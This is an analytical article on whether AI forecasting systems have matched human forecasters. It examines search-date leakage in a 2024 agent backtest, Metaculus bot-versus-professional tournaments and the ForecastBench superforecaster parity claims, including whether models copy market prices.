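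The prices match late May best, but they match early March too closely to rule it out. The fragment also includes one row, dated 29 May 2023, from a table of another asset's past prices. Finance sites often show one year of history by default, so if this was the oldest row in such a table, Google captured the page around the end of May 2024.

A second fragment helps to rule out early March. It lists ether's record high as $4,878.26 and the fall since then as 22.8%, which implies a price of about $3,766 at the time. It also lists two unlabelled price ranges, $3,747 to $3,876 and $3,664 to $3,959. Crypto sites usually give ranges for the past 24 hours and the past seven days. If the wider range covers seven days, the page can't come from the first half of March, because any seven-day period ending then includes 1 March or 8 March, and ether was outside the range on both days. GSR's sheet for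 8 March has ether at $3,983, up 16% in a week, which implies about $3,430 on 1 March. GSR's sheet for 29 May fits, with ether at $3,782, down 2% on the day and up 1% on the week.

GSR's sheet for 8 April lists ether just below the range on a good day for the market, so the week before the cutoff is unlikely as well. The last week of March remains unchecked, and the missing labels leave some doubt. Still, both fragments most likely come from pages Google captured in late May, about six weeks after the search cutoff and a month after the question closed. If so, the run took place after every question in the test had closed.

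The only complete run available contained a leak, but that doesn't mean most runs did. Its question was about a price, and price pages update constantly. However, a third of the test's questions were about economics and business, so other runs may have drawn on similar pages.

In this case the leak would have hurt RTF's forecast. An agent that treated $3,843 as the mid-April price would put ether already above the threshold, when it was more than $500 below. The figure does not appear in RTF's written reasoning, so we can't tell whether it pushed the forecast up. Leaks of this kind can raise or lower a score, because a price from late May is a poor guide to the price on 30 April. But on a question about a Senate vote or a film's audience grade, a later page would usually contain the answer.

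### Was it news or leakage?

RTF could have improved on GPT-4o alone without seeing what happened later, because it had access to six months of news that GPT-4o didn't. For example, knowing how far the TikTok bill had got by mid-April helps a great deal in forecasting whether Congress would pass a ban by 30 April. But this access can't explain why RTF did as well as the crowd, since Manifold's traders could read the same news.

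El Lahib and colleagues found that clean pages gave their model almost no advantage over no pages (0.242 against 0.244), which seems to count against the innocent explanation. But they had removed every page with relevant later information, and the pages that publishers keep up to date are often the most useful. Their cutoff was also the day each question opened, which may have been long before it resolved. RTF forecast at most a month ahead, when recent news should be more useful.

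Researchers could separate the effect of news from that of leakage by running the same agent on a frozen collection of web pages, saved before the questions resolved. FutureSearch built such a benchmark, *Bench to the Future*, in 2025. According to El Lahib and colleagues, it uses live Google search to rank results but returns only pages from the saved collection. The agent can't read anything written later, though FutureSearch acknowledges that the ranking may still reflect later events. If RTF scored about as well on frozen pages as it did with Google's date limit, leakage would be an unlikely explanation for its result. A score that moved back towards 0.210 would mean that the news had helped less than it seemed to.

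An easier fix is to have a program discard any article that obviously contains later information. Paleka and colleagues warn that this can still make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before someone corrected it, and discarding it lets the system avoid a mistake it would have made at the time.

It may be too late to run the frozen test on RTF's own questions, because the test would need copies of the relevant pages from before 15 April 2024. The Wayback Machine, which archives dated copies of web pages, might have some. El Lahib and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard but haven't tested how well it works.

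Paleka and colleagues regard a live test as the gold standard, since nobody can leak an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Researchers usually avoid live tests because they can take months or years, but one with questions like these would have taken about a month. Hsieh, Fu and Chen could have collected a new set when GPT-4o came out in May and had the results by the middle of June, two months before they posted the paper.

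## How have claims of human-level AI forecasting fared since?

FutureSearch criticised three other 2024 papers alongside the RTF paper, each of which had shown less than its title or publicity suggested. FutureSearch considers Halawi and colleagues' system by far the best of the four. Its main Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. The abstract describes the system as nearing the crowd, but the gap of 0.030 is large by the paper's own standard. Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o, and this version came within 0.005 of the crowd on RTF's Manifold questions. The newer model may explain part of that improvement, but a weaker crowd or leaked information would also have narrowed the gap.

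*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of 12 language models with a human crowd's on 31 questions and reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Nine of the models couldn't search the web. The paper counts two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differ by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so anyone scoring up to 0.27 would count as its equal, including someone who always answers 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

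Phan, Khoja and colleagues (2024) made the boldest claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. A thread announcing it drew more than half a million views in two days. Their system gave GPT-4o two prompts and some basic search results. On 177 Metaculus questions it scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after the team recalibrated its forecasts by adjusting every probability with a fitted curve to correct consistent over- or underconfidence. FutureSearch suggests that a fair test would recalibrate the crowd's forecasts too. Halawi also reported that the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

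### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Live tests avoid the leakage that makes backtests hard to trust. Metaculus has run live tests since the third quarter of 2024, when Hsieh, Fu and Chen posted their paper. It compares a team of its "Pros", forecasters it selects for their track record and clear reasoning, with a team of the best bots.

In Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions and ten professionals forecast 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten-bot team by performance on the questions the professionals didn't forecast, so a bot couldn't earn its place through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

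For an outcome that happened, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots would score −15.4. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well. The professionals have led every time:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
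| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The Summer 2026 score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The score's interval is a rough calculation from the score and its p-value of 0.935.

The bots made no clear progress over the first four tournaments, and only the Q4 2024 interval includes zero. These professionals' wins don't refute RTF's reported tie with Manifold's traders, who were weaker opposition, but they do show that even the best bots in the tournaments were well behind the best people in the year after the paper appeared.

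The bots then gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors and too much to attribute to luck with the questions. The further gain of one point by summer could easily be luck. Metaculus warns that the spring result isn't a tie, and the summer result is even less precise. At the bottom of the spring interval, the professionals would typically have given the actual outcome a probability of about 63% when the bots gave it 60%.

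The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern doesn't show that the professionals were more skilled, because a team that is only more confident will also gain a little whenever the likely outcome happens and lose a lot when it doesn't.

Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson reports that four did in summer. The ranking uses total scores, which penalises bots that miss questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions, though its average score would have put it fifth. Most bots are much weaker than the ten selected bots, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

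The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots made their forecasts in the last 90 minutes of that period, so they may have had slightly fresher news.

### Did the model matter more than the structure?

The tournaments are also relevant to RTF's design because Metaculus enters simple bots of its own. These bots generally search the internet, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. They differ mainly in their language model. Metaculus reports that its bot using GPT-4o, which RTF also used, placed fourth among all the bots in the third quarter of 2024. Its bot using OpenAI's o1 won in the first quarter of 2025, and one using o3 came second out of 96 the following quarter.

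Until mid-2025, a good model with a simple prompt and some news could beat nearly every more elaborate bot. The tournament results suggest that search was useful, but that a better model would have helped RTF more than a better hierarchy of agents would. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has published a comparison of RTF and a simple bot on the same questions.

After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers and concluded that scaffolding, the program built around a model, makes a much larger difference once everyone is using a leading model. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's simple bots placed only 18th. Hsieh, Fu and Chen may have been right that scaffolding could help, though GPT-4o may not have been able to make much use of it.

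### The case that AI superforecasters have arrived

In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI systems had reached about the level of superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate human forecasters. Some of his evidence was financial. One founder told him that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. FutureSearch, which in 2024 had doubted that any autonomous AI forecaster was close to the crowd, was now selling its own and claimed to be beating the stock market.

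Alexander believes these accounts, but they come from the companies themselves, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Profits also depend on more than accuracy. Alexander points out that a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person may need hours to find one. A bot could therefore earn more than a superforecaster without being more accurate on any given question.

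He also used two systems to estimate the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, using five minutes and $8 of computing credits, and one from the company Preseen estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know for years whether any of these forecasts was right.

The tournament evidence is stronger. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition of about 50 questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus, which distrusted parity claims based on backtests, still rated its professionals well above standard models in May. Alexander extended the trend for those models to July and added nine months' progress to account for scaffolding. He estimated that the best bots would score about 31 points and the professionals 36, with parity about six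 months away. He concludes, more cautiously than his title suggests, that the best people and the best bots are too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says he changed his mind for similar reasons. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, mainly because they can do a week of human research in half an hour. One had read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in its success. On 20 August, bots held first place and four other top-ten places in the unfinished Summer Metaculus Cup, but he compares such results to exhibition matches.

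### What does parity on ForecastBench mean?

Two weeks after Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, with results from its own live test. The institute runs the test every two weeks with 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of political violence.

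The superforecasters answered questions only once, in July 2024, so newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If a forecaster's squared error is 0.08 and the market price's is 0.10, the adjusted score is −0.02.

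For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as partly due to the forecaster and partly due to the question. Two forecasters with no questions in common can then be compared through others who share questions with both. This works only if questions that are hard for one forecaster are about equally hard for the rest, and each additional forecaster needed to connect the two adds uncertainty.

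*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By then, several models had overtaken the median member of the public, who had ranked second a year earlier. By January 2026 the gap between the best AI entries and the superforecasters had narrowed to 0.017, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). Systems from xAI and Cassi AI tied as the best AI entries. xAI gave its model a question and standard tools and averaged eight forecasts, while Cassi AI used a long pipeline that generated sub-questions, filtered the search results and combined several models.

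In July, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked Cassi's system first among the AI entries. Its difference from the superforecasters had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large in the same direction would occur about 41% of the time. As with RTF and the Manifold crowd, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The institute says the confidence intervals overlap substantially and the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

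*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports adjusted scores on market questions of −0.0220 for Cassi and −0.0173 for the superforecasters. If the two samples are independent, the published intervals imply that Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as GPT-4.5's overall gap in October.

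Cassi also forecast over shorter periods. The entry is dated 10 May 2026, so any question that had resolved by Dominus's cutoff of 11 August took about three months at most, while the superforecasters' questions had two years to resolve. The adjustment corrects for how wrong the market was, but not for any tendency of people or AI systems to forecast better over shorter periods.

### Is the human benchmark out of date?

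Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute's own caveats include the same point. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. AI systems that matched these forecasts would therefore not necessarily match a superforecasting team at its best.

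It also criticizes some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, for being dataset questions. They suit a system that can look up figures quickly and are a weaker test of judgment in unfamiliar situations.

The published scores make progress harder to follow. ForecastBench now uses an index on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, and the AI system Cassi had 76.6.

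The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus attributes their fall to the conversion, which adds the same amount to everyone's adjusted score. That amount had grown by 37% since April. Without the conversion, April's best AI system was about 0.0025 behind the market price and August's was about 0.022 ahead of it, so the AI systems had improved much more than the index showed.

### Are the systems copying the market?

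ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying market prices is a sensible way to score well because they are accurate, but it shows little about a model's own judgment. Good Judgment argues that nobody has established whether the newer leading models forecast independently.

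Dominus calculated that repeating the market price given in the prompt would score 70.93 on the index, and using the price on the due date would score 72.26. Cassi scored 76.6, so simple copying can't explain its position. But Cassi's system does use market prices. In the version described in January, a language model reviewed any forecast that differed widely from the market's, and this review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

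The superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying is therefore a reason to doubt that ForecastBench measures independent forecasting, but it doesn't show that only the AI systems had help. Most systems do much better with the price. ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without it, little better than guessing, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

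Dominus found that, of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and each result would be significant if tested alone. Dominus defends using these uncorrected figures on the grounds that others had already singled out the two. That defence is weak for Cassi, because the institute had picked it out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

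The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the test was a backtest starting in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, so it covers too few decisions to show much about forecasting in general.

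The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 snapshot. There was no sign of results by early December.
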